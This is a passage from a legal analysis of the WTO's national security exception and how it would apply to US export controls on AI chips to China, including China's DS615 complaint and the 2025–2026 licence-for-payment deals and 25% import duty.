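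Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that better evidence would have helped the United States, given how high the threshold is. They are probably right about 2020. The label was a mild response to events that Washington called an extraordinary threat, and the other measures left most of the relationship unchanged.

### Areas of action

The panel worked out what an emergency is by comparing the emergency clause with the other two, which cover nuclear materials and military supply. It observed that those two clauses name "areas of action" in which security interests may be at stake, but "do not speak to the magnitude or gravity of the situation".

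This may be the most useful sentence in the report for dual-use goods. A government can apparently restrict them under the military supply clause even in peacetime, without showing that its relations with anyone are near breakdown, as long as the restriction relates to the kind of military traffic the clause describes.

The remark is not a ruling on the military supply clause, which the United States had not invoked. *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, an academic paper, notes that WTO members have so far relied only on the emergency clause.

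The panel's grammatical reading also makes the clause harder to satisfy in one way, because the government's *action* must relate to military supply. A panel can therefore ask how the restriction itself relates to goods being supplied to an army. On the American reading, it would be enough for the government's security *interests* to relate to military supply, and nearly any advanced industry could meet that description.

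*Security Exceptions Redux* warns against treating the clause as an easy way to avoid the emergency test. A government would still need facts that link the trade to military purposes. A list of "strategic goods" would not provide those facts, because nickel, grain and leather shoes can all be strategic at the right time and place.

### Who should weigh the threat?

The United States rejected the rulings. In its notice of appeal in Norway's case, the United States (2023) called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review". Because it appealed, WTO members have not adopted the reports.

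In *The WTO's War on National Sovereignty Has Begun*, published in The National Interest, the former economics professor William Hawkins makes a fuller version of the sovereignty argument. He argues that defending the country is a government's first duty and that a panel of "foreign judges" has neither the capacity nor the authority to decide what that duty requires. He considers the WTO's purpose, helping companies trade, an inferior goal. He adds that modern defence depends on a country's whole industrial base, so economic policy and security policy are hard to separate. He wants the United States to refuse to take part in such cases.

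Hawkins's point about industry is reasonable, because a country without steel mills or chip factories would be in trouble in a long war, and panels that look for a rupture between governments will miss that danger. Kim's *Chip Security* (2025) similarly criticizes the panels for relying on a static idea of national security.

Hawkins misdescribes the rulings when he claims that the WTO can now set aside any country's security concerns. Both panels asked a narrower question, about the state of relations between governments. The steel panel did not decide whether the United States needs a steel industry for its defence, or whether tariffs were a sensible way to keep one. The Hong Kong panel stated that it was "in no way questioning" the importance of human rights and democracy to the United States.

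Defenders of review worry about protectionism. Dinh argues that unlimited discretion would make Article XXI a convenient excuse for it. Third World Network reported that China accused the United States of using the article this way to justify its metal tariffs.

The tariffs are a good example of what the defenders fear. They protected an industry that had long lobbied for protection, they applied to military allies, and the United States waived them for some countries that accepted quotas instead. But the Hong Kong label protected no American industry, so the case for reviewing it has to rest on the text, which applies even when a government is sincere.

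*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* notes that the United States apparently accepts "non-violation" claims against security measures. In these claims, a country argues that it has lost benefits it could reasonably expect from the treaty, even though nobody broke a rule. Such claims are hard to win, but they would let a panel assess the harm without judging the security decision.

### Rivalry in peacetime

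Under the December 2022 standard, decades of competition over technology and military power are not an emergency when the two countries still trade, exchange ambassadors and hold summits. Each surviving tie is evidence against an emergency, as is each official statement that the relationship is stable. The length of the competition does not help establish an emergency either, because the panel understood the term to mean something outside the ordinary course of events that calls for urgent action.

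Kim says the panels confined the exception to war or a "complete severance" of diplomatic, trade and political relations. This slightly overstates the test, since the Hong Kong panel said that a near-breakdown in relations can be enough and that an emergency need not amount to war. Still, no government has yet met the standard without an armed conflict or a complete break in relations.

*Security Exceptions Redux* concludes that a government may be more likely to win a trade case if it cuts ties than if it acts with restraint, and that it can restore those ties a few years later. The Hong Kong case partly supports this, because Congress had chosen to spare imports and the panel counted that against the United States. The incentive is probably weak on its own, since a rupture between large economies does far more damage than losing a trade case. It could matter more to a government that already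 wants to escalate and is looking for a legal justification.

A long rivalry can also include real emergencies, such as a blockade or a clash between warships. The emergency clause might cover restrictions that a government adopts during the crisis, but it would be harder to apply to controls that were already years old when the crisis began. A government could also point to a war elsewhere that involves its rival, since the panel accepted that an emergency may arise between other countries. The government would still have to show a plausible link between that war and its restrictions.

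A country that wants to restrict sensitive goods but otherwise keep trading with its rival therefore has better prospects under the military supply clause. It would have to prove where the goods are going, but it would not have to claim that relations have collapsed.

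## China's complaint against the US chip controls

China requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls on 12 December 2022, about nine weeks after BIS issued the first of them. If the case, DS615, reaches a panel, the panel will probably find that the controls breach WTO rules and that the emergency clause does not excuse them. The United States would then have to rely on the military supply clause, which clearly lets a government keep chips from a foreign army but is much harder to apply to a foreign country's whole commercial market.

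### The dispute so far

China has updated its complaint three times, with a revised request in February 2023 and additions in September 2023 and January 2025. The January 2025 addition came a month after Washington announced new controls. In it, Jaffe reports, China pointed out that BIS presumed it would approve licences for exports to other countries. China also objected that companies headquartered in China needed licences wherever they operated.

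China accuses the United States of restricting civilian goods to hold back other countries' technology "and to preserve its technology edge". It also objects to the reach of the foreign direct product rule. At a WTO meeting in April 2023, China compared the rule to requiring a European novelist who writes with an American pen to ask Washington for permission to publish in Chinese. The comparison appears in *Research on Interpretation and Application of WTO Security Exception Provisions* (2024), by E Xiaomei, a law professor at Inner Mongolia University.

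The United States agreed in January 2023 to hold consultations but replied, as it does in every security case, that the WTO cannot review such matters. Few governments share this view. E Xiaomei cites a count by another Chinese scholar, Li Xiaoling, which found that of the 42 WTO members that took part in the recent security disputes, only the United States argued throughout that panels could not decide them.

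Washington cited the security exceptions in GATT, GATS and TRIPS without saying which clause covered the chip controls. It would have to choose one if the dispute went to a panel. In the dispute over Hong Kong's origin labels, the panel held that a government must identify the clause it relies on.

Russia and Taiwan asked to join the consultations. WTO rules allow a member to join if the defending member agrees that the applicant has a substantial trade interest. The United States turned Russia down, saying it would not do business as usual after the invasion of Ukraine and that Russia's claimed interest was not well founded. It accepted Taiwan's request. In a letter to Taiwan's representative, the US ambassador to the WTO, María Pagán (2023), noted that Taiwan's industry had earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. She repeated that the WTO could not review security issues.

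China could have requested a panel as early as February 2023, but it had not done so when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026. It has some reason for caution. E Xiaomei calls the security exception a double-edged sword because China might need it to defend its own measures, such as its internet restrictions.

### China's seven claims

| Provision | What China alleges | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
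| GATT Article I:1 | The United States applies easier export formalities to goods bound for other members than to like goods bound for China. | Good on the text, but untested against security controls |
| GATT Article XI:1 | The controls restrict exports to China. | Very strong |
| GATT Article X:1 | The United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the new requirements. | Narrow, because the article covers only rules of general application and a win would not remove the controls |
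| GATT Article X:3 | Officials do not administer the rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way. | Uncertain, because China would need evidence of how officials handle applications |
| TRIMS Article 2 | The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI. | Adds little, because it depends on the Article XI claim |
| TRIPS Article 28 | The controls prevent patent owners from transferring or licensing their patents. | Probably weak, because the controls mainly restrict goods and know-how, not patent rights |
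| GATS Article VI | The United States unreasonably administers its limits on Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers and offers no prompt review. | Doubtful, because part of the article applies only to services that the United States has promised to open |

The Article XI:1 claim could be enough to win the case, since earlier panels treated discretionary licences as restrictions. WTO members can challenge a rule "as such", so China would not have to identify a sale that BIS had blocked. Jaffe thinks China could argue that the policy of refusing licences amounts to a rule.

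The complaint also covers amendments and replacements, so it might extend to the changes BIS made in 2026. But China would have to state in its panel request which measures break which provisions. The complainants in the raw materials case failed to do this.

### Is there an emergency?

Advanced chips are not nuclear materials, even if they help China develop weapons of mass destruction, so the United States would have to rely on one of the exception's other two clauses.

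Under the emergency clause, the United States would need to show that its relations with China were at or near breakdown when it imposed the controls. Its best evidence from 2022 is China's military exercises around Taiwan that August, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island. But Presidents Biden and Xi met in Indonesia in November, five weeks after the first chip rule, and the two countries kept their embassies open and continued to trade heavily.

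Later events make the argument harder to sustain. The US treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, visited China in July 2023. In November 2025 the two governments reached a trade deal in which Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries and China eased controls on minerals. The United States will struggle to show that its relationship with China is close to rupture when it bargains over its security controls in trade talks.

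E Xiaomei concludes that the two countries are not close to war or a breakdown in relations. Jaffe is more sympathetic to the American defence but also considers the emergency requirement its greatest difficulty.

### Are AI chips implements of war?

The military supply clause covers trade in weapons and "implements of war" whoever the buyer is, but it covers trade in other goods only if that trade serves "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. If AI chips were implements of war, the United States would not have to show anything about the chips' Chinese buyers.

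In his 2021 article, *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, Ikeda limits "implements of war" to items designed or mainly used for war. He bases this on the preceding words, "arms" and "ammunition", which have no other use. If the term covered anything useful to an army, it would include soldiers' shoes, and the separate test for other goods would be redundant.

Older treaties support a narrow meaning. Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su, in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, cite a 1925 convention on the arms trade whose main category was weapons "exclusively designed and intended for land, sea or aerial warfare". They also cite the 1794 Jay Treaty between Britain and the United States, which let warring states seize shipbuilding materials such as timber, tar and hemp but listed them separately from implements of war.

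Svetlicinii and Su find Ikeda's distinction between military-grade and ordinary chips practical, but do not think it is clear in the treaty text. They leave open whether technology for making weapons might count as an implement of war. Even so, Nvidia's H200 would be a poor candidate, because it is a standard commercial processor that BIS controls for its computing power, not for any military feature. A panel would probably treat it as one of the "other goods" and ask about the purpose of the trade.

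### Whose purpose counts?

In this clause, "traffic" means trade. For traffic in other goods, the French text uses *commerce* and the Spanish uses *comercio*. The trade itself must therefore have a military purpose, so a chip does not meet the test just because an army could use it.

Nvidia sells processors to make money, whoever buys them, so the buyer's plans are better evidence than Nvidia's motive of whether a sale supplies an army. Ikeda argues that the parties must know, at least to some extent, that the trade will supply the military, so it is not enough that goods reach an army by chance or that the parties were careless about where they might end up.

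The exporting government's view matters too. In August 1947, a US delegate told the other negotiators that the clause would cover an export if the government was "satisfied that the purpose of the transaction was to supply a military establishment". American lawyers could argue that this leaves the decision to the US government, although recent panels have held that they must decide for themselves whether a measure falls within one of the listed settings. The delegate was also referring to a government's view of a transaction, and it is hard to show that officials formed such a view when their policy is to refuse nearly everyone.

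Buyers who supply a rival's army will rarely admit it, so a clause that required proof of their intentions would be almost useless. Ikeda avoids this problem by reading "relating to" to cover measures primarily aimed at preventing military trade. A panel would consider what the government believed when it acted, but would test that belief against the measure's design rather than simply accept what the government's lawyers said later. On this reading, the clause allows a government to block some innocent sales.

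The equivalent clause in GATS, the services agreement, covers services that supply a military establishment and has no separate category for weapons. Even if chips were implements of war, the United States would therefore have to show a link to military supply in order to defend its limits on Americans' work at Chinese chip factories.

### How far does "indirectly" reach?

A "military establishment" seems to include more than fighting units. Svetlicinii and Su point to the US National Security Act of July 1947, which created a "National Military Establishment" that included a Munitions Board and a Research and Development Board. The Act shows that Americans at the time could use the term for a whole defence bureaucracy, though it cannot be the source of GATT's wording, which already appeared in the US draft charter of 1946. The term would cover a military laboratory but not a private factory,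 and that gap worried Australia.

Before the Second World War, Australia banned iron ore exports to Japan because it expected Japan's military to use the metal. In August 1947 its delegate pointed out that the ore would first have gone to ordinary smelters, and he doubted that a smelter was a military establishment. Australia proposed an exception for export bans on exhaustible resources that a country considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security".

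Other countries thought Australia's proposal was far too broad. The US delegate said a government could use it to restrict almost anything in the world, and Canada and Norway raised similar concerns. The United States offered to add "directly or indirectly" to the military supply clause instead, and Australia withdrew its proposal. The US delegation had rejected the same words in July, when the War Department's representative suggested them.

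The exchange supports both sides in DS615. It shows that goods can pass through civilian hands and several stages of production before they reach an army. Australia was concerned about factories that made war materials only part of the time. But the negotiators refused to cover everything that might matter to a country's security in the long run. E Xiaomei argues that the US chip controls have much the same effect as the wording the negotiators rejected.

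Iron ore also had a closer connection to war in the 1930s than it does now. Ikeda cites a 1939 Japanese government steel plan that put army and navy demand at 1,429,000 tons and general civilian demand at 1,266,000 tons. In the United States in 2010, defence took about 3% of the steel supply. Australia could reasonably assume that a large share of any shipment would serve Japan's military. The United States would need some basis for a similar assumption about AI chips in China, where internet companies buy them in huge numbers.

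### Does military-civil fusion change the answer?

The United States could find that basis in military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces. In 2014, President Xi called for military innovation to rely more on the private sector. In 2017, the government planned for military and civilian researchers to share laboratories and equipment, and encouraged private companies to supply the army directly, according to Svetlicinii and Su.

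This policy weakens China's argument that the controls must be excessive because the buyers are commercial. If an army buys much of its technology from private companies, a government that looks only for military customers will miss many of the army's suppliers. The government could reasonably refuse a licence because a cloud company has military contracts or shares a research centre with a military university.

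But a policy that encourages companies to supply the army does not show that a particular company does so, or that it is buying chips for that purpose. If the policy were enough, the United States could ban cotton exports to Chinese clothing companies because one of them might make army uniforms. Ikeda and E Xiaomei both use cotton to illustrate this consequence.

China could also make the same argument against US companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have cloud contracts with the Pentagon, so China would have better evidence that they supply the military than the United States has for many Chinese companies. If a national policy were enough to make every commercial buyer a military supplier, almost any country could cut off another's technology industry in peacetime. Military-civil fusion is therefore more useful as evidence that some Chinese buyers may supply the army than as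 a reason not to examine whether a particular buyer does.

### How likely must military use be?

The main factor in Ikeda's test is how likely the goods are to reach an army. In his examples, a government could block a semiconductor sale to a wholesaler that often deals with a military factory, but could not justify blocking one to Netflix's local data centre because an official hated Netflix. A ban without any screening can pass if much of the trade is probably military, as with a special commercial chip used in missile guidance. Otherwise it looks suspicious. Ikeda imagines a country that bans exports of two turtle species, one common and one endangered, because customs officers cannot tell them apart. If it normally exports 100,000 common turtles for every endangered one, people will doubt that the ban is meant to protect the endangered species.

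A licence requirement needs less justification than a ban, because officials use applications to find out who the buyers are. BIS's licence requirement would therefore be easier to defend than its presumption of denial. The case-by-case reviews BIS introduced in January 2026 for chips such as the H200 help the US defence. But the cap on shipments and the priority for American customers have no obvious bearing on whether a Chinese buyer supplies the army.

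On sensitivity, Ikeda would accept a lower likelihood for items that could change the military balance. He suggests that a high-level supercomputer might be one, which helps the United States because such machines can contain thousands of AI chips. But he also considers whether an item has few commercial uses. In his main discussion, either condition can justify a looser check, but in his conclusion he seems to require both. This makes a big difference for AI chips, which may be very valuable to an army but mostly serve commercial customers.

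Military tension has the least textual support of the factors, because the clause does not mention it. Ikeda infers this factor partly from the Australian embargo, which began in 1938, four years before Japan attacked Australia. A panel might accept tension as evidence that an army is likely to want the goods. It should be wary of going further, because a state could then rely on tension without meeting the stricter test in the emergency clause.

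Svetlicinii and Su ask for firmer evidence of purpose and divide the test into two stages. To put an item on its control list, a government would have to show a possible military use. To refuse a licence, it would have to show that it had reason to think the particular shipment was likely to supply an army, without relying on evidence it found afterwards. AI chips would pass the first stage, but a government that applies a general presumption of denial largely skips the inquiry into individual sales that the second stage requires.

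E Xiaomei takes a stricter view. She argues that the United States must prove that the restricted goods have a clear military use, and that controls covering both civilian and military users fail. She also cites two scholars, Olga Hrynkiv and Saskia Lavrijssen, who consider a total ban on semiconductor exports to China harder to justify than item-by-item licensing, though the United States has never imposed such a ban. Her reading fits the word "purpose" well but leaves too little room for uncertainty. It also applies better to the controls of 2022 to 2024 than to the later case-by-case reviews.

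Jaffe is the most favourable to the United States, rating the security defence between a close call and likely to succeed. He relies on a January 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, and concludes that even a ban on commercial-grade chips probably meets the clause.

The report is useful evidence that the army wants the chips and that sellers can evade the controls, but it does not show what share of Chinese demand is military. Under Svetlicinii and Su's test, it came too late to justify the rules of October 2022 and October 2023, though the United States could cite it for later ones. The Hong Kong panel's reading of "relating to" requires a link to military trade, not just the plausible link between the controls and US security that Jaffe suggests would largely satisfy the phrase.

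Ikeda's approach is the most workable of the four because it allows for military buyers' secrecy without treating every buyer as military. It makes the case over AI chips closer than E Xiaomei suggests, but it probably would not justify a near-total refusal to sell to commercial companies.

### What could the United States prove?

Under paragraph (a), the United States could withhold its intelligence about Chinese buyers. In the Russian transit case, Canada said that a government still had to meet a low threshold of proof, perhaps with public information. The EU wanted governments to at least explain why they could not share the information they withheld.

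Svetlicinii and Su fear that panels will accept proof that an item *could* have a military use, because they cannot demand more. The purpose test would then be ineffective, since a government could satisfy it by citing a product's specifications. *Dual-Use Items and the WTO*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of World Trade*, proposes standards of proof for the clause in response to this uncertainty.

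A product's specifications sometimes show who will use it. In the 1949 Czechoslovak case, the United States described an application to export ball bearings for farm machinery. Its experts concluded from the bearings' size, type and precision that they were really for aircraft or other military equipment. An AI chip's specifications do not show its user, since the same processor can run a chatbot or help design a missile. The United States would need evidence about the buyer, such as military contracts, procurement notices or a history of diversion. Companies, journalists and researchers can often find such evidence in public sources, so the United States could not justify presenting none by citing secrecy.

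### What were the controls for?

American officials have given China some of its best evidence. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". The government's National Security Strategy, published days after the rule, tied semiconductor supply chains to American competitiveness as well as security. Both statements echo the 2018 law that authorizes the controls.

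Other statements were about the military. When BIS announced the October 2022 rule, its assistant secretary for export administration, Thea Rozman Kendler, said China was using supercomputing and AI to modernise its armed forces and watch its own citizens. Sullivan said in April 2023 that the controls focused on a few countries "intent on challenging us militarily". In October 2023, BIS described the chips it was restricting as "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, another official cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and ability to repress human rights.

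Kendler's statement deserves more weight than the later ones because she made it before China complained to the WTO. Officials who spoke afterwards knew that a panel might consider their statements. E Xiaomei accepts that national security was one of the motives, but she thinks the main one was to contain China's technological progress and keep the US ahead.

Mixed motives would probably not defeat the American claim of good faith, just as they did not defeat Russia's. Unlike typical protectionism, the chip controls reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese chipmakers a reason to replace American suppliers. The United States can credibly say it accepts those losses for security.

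The leadership statements weaken the US defense more under the words "relating to". Ikeda argues that a measure aimed at a rival's economy, with little connection to military supply, fails the clause even if the government sincerely believes that holding back the rival's whole technology sector will make it safer. The human rights rationale also does not fit the clause unless, as Svetlicinii and Su note, the military itself is using the goods to commit abuses.

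A panel would also consider the design of the rules as well as speeches. The limits on computing power and the presumption of denial would keep chips from the army but also slow commercial AI development, so they fit both a military and a commercial explanation. Special rules for companies with known military ties fit the military explanation better, while licences granted in return for payment make that explanation harder to believe.

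### One chip, three buyers

If a Chinese military laboratory ordered 1,000 H200s to simulate weapons, the United States could refuse a licence under any of the four readings, because the laboratory belongs to a military establishment and the sale would supply it directly. This would be true even if the laboratory also planned to use the chips for medical research.

If the buyer were a commercial cloud company that rents computing power to thousands of customers, China might argue that the company would not be supplying chips to the army, since the chips would never leave its data centre. That argument would probably fail, because Australia's iron ore would not have reached Japan's army in its original form either. If the company had a contract to run military software, it would resemble Ikeda's wholesaler, and the United States would have a good defence.

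The harder case is a cloud company with no known military customers. Jaffe's reasoning would probably allow a refusal, because the army has obtained such chips before, but E Xiaomei's would not. Svetlicinii and Su would ask what officials knew about this company when they refused the licence. Under Ikeda's approach, the answer depends on whether the chips' military value can make up for their wide commercial use. A panel would probably accept a licence requirement, and a refusal based on the company's record or its failure to answer questions, but would be less likely to accept a presumption of refusal for every cloud company in China.

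Finally, suppose a chip factory wants to buy a machine for making similar processors. The factory resembles the smelter Australia had in mind, because its products could pass through other companies before reaching the army. If the factory made chips for missiles, the United States could refuse to sell it the machine, even if the factory also made chips for phones.

But the American equipment controls depend largely on how advanced a factory's chips are, not on who buys them. The United States could argue that this is the only practical approach, since a chipmaking machine works for years and nobody can screen its future output when it is sold. The same uncertainty makes it hard to show that the purchase is *for the purpose* of supplying the army. By contrast, when Australia's embargo was in force, Japan's military was taking more steel than ordinary civilian users. Without evidence that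 military customers matter to the factory, refusing to sell it the machine looks like part of a long-term plan to limit China's industrial capacity, and the negotiators of 1947 declined to write an exception for long-term plans.

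## Chip licences granted for payment or concessions

Since August 2025 the United States has loosened its chip controls twice in return for money and once for easier access to Chinese minerals. These deals give China a new argument against the American security defence, because a government that thinks a chip threatens its security would not normally sell permission to export it. The argument is strong against the payments but much weaker against the licence requirement.

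### The 15% revenue share

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. By August the administration had reversed that decision, and Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bid for Cut of Chip Revenue Risks ‘Dangerous World’* (2025). President Trump had first asked for 20%. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", as Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* reports.

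Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and it is unclear whether Washington collected any of it. In December Trump extended the approach to more powerful chips. According to Lawfare, he wanted 25% for the H200 and similar arrangements for AMD and Intel.

The US Constitution was an obstacle to the payments because it provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Experts told TechTarget that the payments would probably face a legal challenge. heise online's *AI Chips for China* explains that the government tried to get round the clause by collecting the money as an import duty.

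### The January 2026 rule and the 25% duty

On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 exports to China case by case, and a 25% duty on importing the same chips into the United States took effect. The BIS rule does not mention the duty, and the two are less directly connected than Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) suggests by listing the tariff among the conditions for a licence.

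TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so the Bureau of Industry and Security still presumes it will refuse a licence for an H200 shipped straight from Taiwan to Shanghai. The laboratory tests must also take place in US customs territory. A Chinese buyer's chips therefore have to enter the United States first, and the importer pays the duty when they do. The United States normally refunds most of an import duty if the goods leave again, but Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out refunds.

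The duty covers two narrow performance bands, one that includes the H200 and another that includes AMD's MI325X. Chips for large American data centres, startups, research, repairs, public bodies and several other uses are exempt. The duty therefore falls mostly on chips that will leave the country, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as applying to products not intended for use in the United States.

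The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each buyer's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

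Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The American policy seems to remain in place, since Morrison Foerster's summary of the November chip rule lists no change to it. For now, a WTO ruling against the US controls on the H200 would do little to get more of the chips into China.

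### The suspended ownership rule

The third deal involved no payment. China was tightening its controls on minerals when BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, each government agreed to hold back some of its restrictions. BIS suspended the ownership rule from 10 November, about six weeks after publishing it.

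The suspension is still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason and does not mention China.

Chinese officials were more open about the exchange. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November the commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, and that the ministry said it was acting on a consensus from the eighth round of trade talks. The talks were held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*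 (2026) reports that China later extended until 27 January 2027 its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

BIS has not repealed the ownership rule. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will come back into force in January 2027 without any new finding that security requires it.

### Is a revenue share a charge or a restriction?

Article XI:1 does not cover taxes and other charges on exports. GATT treats these more leniently because a buyer can pay a tax and still get the goods, whereas a quota or a refused licence stops the sale at any price. Members can also see what a tax costs and negotiate it down. Unlike China, the United States has made no general promise to avoid export taxes, so GATT would allow it to tax chip exports to every destination at 15%.

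The United States would breach the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I if it taxed H20 exports to China but not to Japan, because the rule covers "charges of any kind" connected with exportation. China would find this easier to prove than its existing Article I claim, which concerns licensing formalities.

The United States might call the payment a licence fee. Article VIII of GATT limits such fees to the approximate cost of the service and bars governments from using them to raise revenue. On $1 billion of sales, a 15% share would be $150 million, far more than it costs to process an application. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against an American customs fee of about 0.2% of a shipment's value because the fee had no upper limit and so could exceed the cost of processing the goods.

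Neither label would take the licence requirement outside Article XI:1. Nvidia and AMD negotiated terms for particular chips, including the payment, but they still needed licences that officials could refuse, and the restriction remained for everyone else. If any company could export by paying 15%, the United States could argue that it had replaced the restriction with a tax.

Arguing that the companies volunteered would not help either. Peng (2025), in *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash*, points out that the 1988 ruling on Japanese chips applied Article XI to government measures even though compliance was officially voluntary. Nvidia had at least as much reason to cooperate as the Japanese chipmakers, since it could not sell the H20 in China without Washington's permission.

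Using the exclusion for charges would also be awkward for the United States, because its lawyers would have to tell a WTO panel that the payment was a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The Tax Policy Center calls it an export tax. Lawfare argues that the arrangement also breaks the Export Control Reform Act, which bars BIS from charging fees for licence applications. A panel would not decide either point of American law, but it could quote what the government had told American courts.

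### Does the import duty break a zero-tariff promise?

An import duty avoids the Constitution's ban on export taxes but is subject to the maximum rates the United States promised under GATT Article II. In 1996 the United States joined the Information Technology Agreement, whose members agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and related goods. They wrote the zero rates into their GATT commitments, so the zero rates apply to goods from every WTO member.

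The proclamation applies the 25% duty to goods in three tariff categories, covering computer processing units, other computer units and computer parts. All three are on the agreement's list. A 25% duty on goods with a promised maximum of zero is a very clear breach of Article II.

The duty may also breach Article V, which Ukraine invoked against Russia. That article exempts goods from customs duties when they cross a country on a journey that begins and ends elsewhere, as an H200 does when it travels from Taiwan to China through an American laboratory. The United States would reply that importers formally enter these chips into its market before exporting them. This reply is weaker than it would be for an ordinary import, because US rules leave the importers little choice.

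China would need to file a new complaint, because its current one concerns export controls. It could do so even though the chips come from Taiwan. In a 1997 case, the Appellate Body let the United States challenge Europe's import rules for bananas even though it exported hardly any bananas. Taiwan has a more obvious trade interest, but it is unlikely to sue because it depends on American military support.

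The security exception offers the duty little protection. Trump imposed the duty under Section 232, the law behind the steel tariffs, after the Commerce Department found that the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs. Dependence on imports is a reasonable security concern, but the duty exempts most chips that Americans will use. It falls mainly on chips that are about to be re-exported, which do not make the United States more dependent on foreign factories.

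The United States might argue that the duty makes exports to China more expensive and so leaves more chips for American buyers, but this aim would still have to fit one of the exception's clauses. The clause on emergencies in international relations fits poorly, because the steel panels found that problems with foreign supply were not such an emergency. The military supply clause fits even worse, because the duty applies to H200s that exporters must certify are not for military users.

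### Can a security control be for sale?

China would say the deals reveal the real purpose of the controls. Nvidia's payment of 15% to Washington doesn't change whether an H20 helps the Chinese army. Fortune (2025) wrote that the August deal turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip", and the haggling over the percentage supports that description. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* also supports it, reporting that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

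China could also use the exception's wording against the United States. Even if only Washington may judge whether a control is necessary, it must actually make that judgment, and a government that waives a control for money may not consider the control necessary.

That argument goes too far if it requires necessity to be permanent. Governments reconsider what security requires as technology changes and a policy's drawbacks become clearer. By 2026 Nvidia had newer and more powerful chips than the H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumed it would refuse licences to export them to China. Kessler said in BIS's January announcement that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that the H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The second reason is partly commercial. But Beijing limited imports of the chips to avoid dependence on American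 technology, so selling them plausibly gives Washington some strategic advantage.

A commercial motive alongside a security one would not decide the case, just as it did not decide the dispute over Russia's transit ban. If the United States could lawfully refuse every H200 sale, it is hard to see why allowing some sales to screened buyers should make the remaining control unlawful. A panel that ruled that it did would encourage governments never to compromise.

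The January rule is also more closely tied to military supply than the near-total refusal it replaced. Applicants must list the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely and explain how the buyer will keep military users off the machines. Cloud companies need BIS's approval before passing on model weights trained on the chips to customers not named in the application. These conditions would help the United States show that it was screening for military customers and not simply holding back a rival's industry.

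A government's right to ban a sale for security reasons does not let it grant exceptions on any terms it likes. Suppose the United States licensed chips only to Chinese companies that bought American soybeans. The soybean condition would not be a security measure, even if the ban were. A 15% payment is no different, because it does nothing to keep chips from an army. It may even do harm, since the Tax Policy Center warned that it would encourage smuggling.

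The same problem affects the special treatment of chips that pass through the United States. Laboratory tests can confirm that a shipment contains the chips the exporter declared, but BIS could presumably approve a trustworthy laboratory in Taiwan. The rule instead sends the chips through the United States, where they are exposed to the duty. China could ask why an H200 tested in Taiwan is so much more dangerous than one tested in the United States that it should face a presumption of denial. The United States may have an answer, such as closer supervision by its own officials, but this part of the January policy looks the most like a way to raise money.

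The ownership rule is easier to defend. American arms makers use gallium and germanium in radar and infrared equipment, so the United States accepted a security risk from Chinese subsidiaries in return for reducing a risk to its own military supplies. Arms control treaties rest on similar exchanges. However, BIS has not given this or any other explanation for the extension, which weakens the defence. If BIS enforces the rule again, a panel would want to know which security interest it protects and why protecting that interest could wait for more than a year.

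On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to ban exports of Nvidia's next generation of chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual licences, according to Völkerrechtsblog. American lawyers could cite the vote as evidence that the security concern behind the controls is sincere and widely shared, but Chinese lawyers could reply that the committee acted because it thought the president was trading security away.

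A panel would probably not infer from these deals that the October 2022 controls were a pretext, since BIS adopted them almost three years before the first payment and under a different president. The deals are better evidence about the current controls. But panels assess each measure separately, so the United States could lose on the payment and the duty and still show that its licence requirement was a good-faith security measure. It would then have to satisfy the military supply clause, and the payments would not help it do so.

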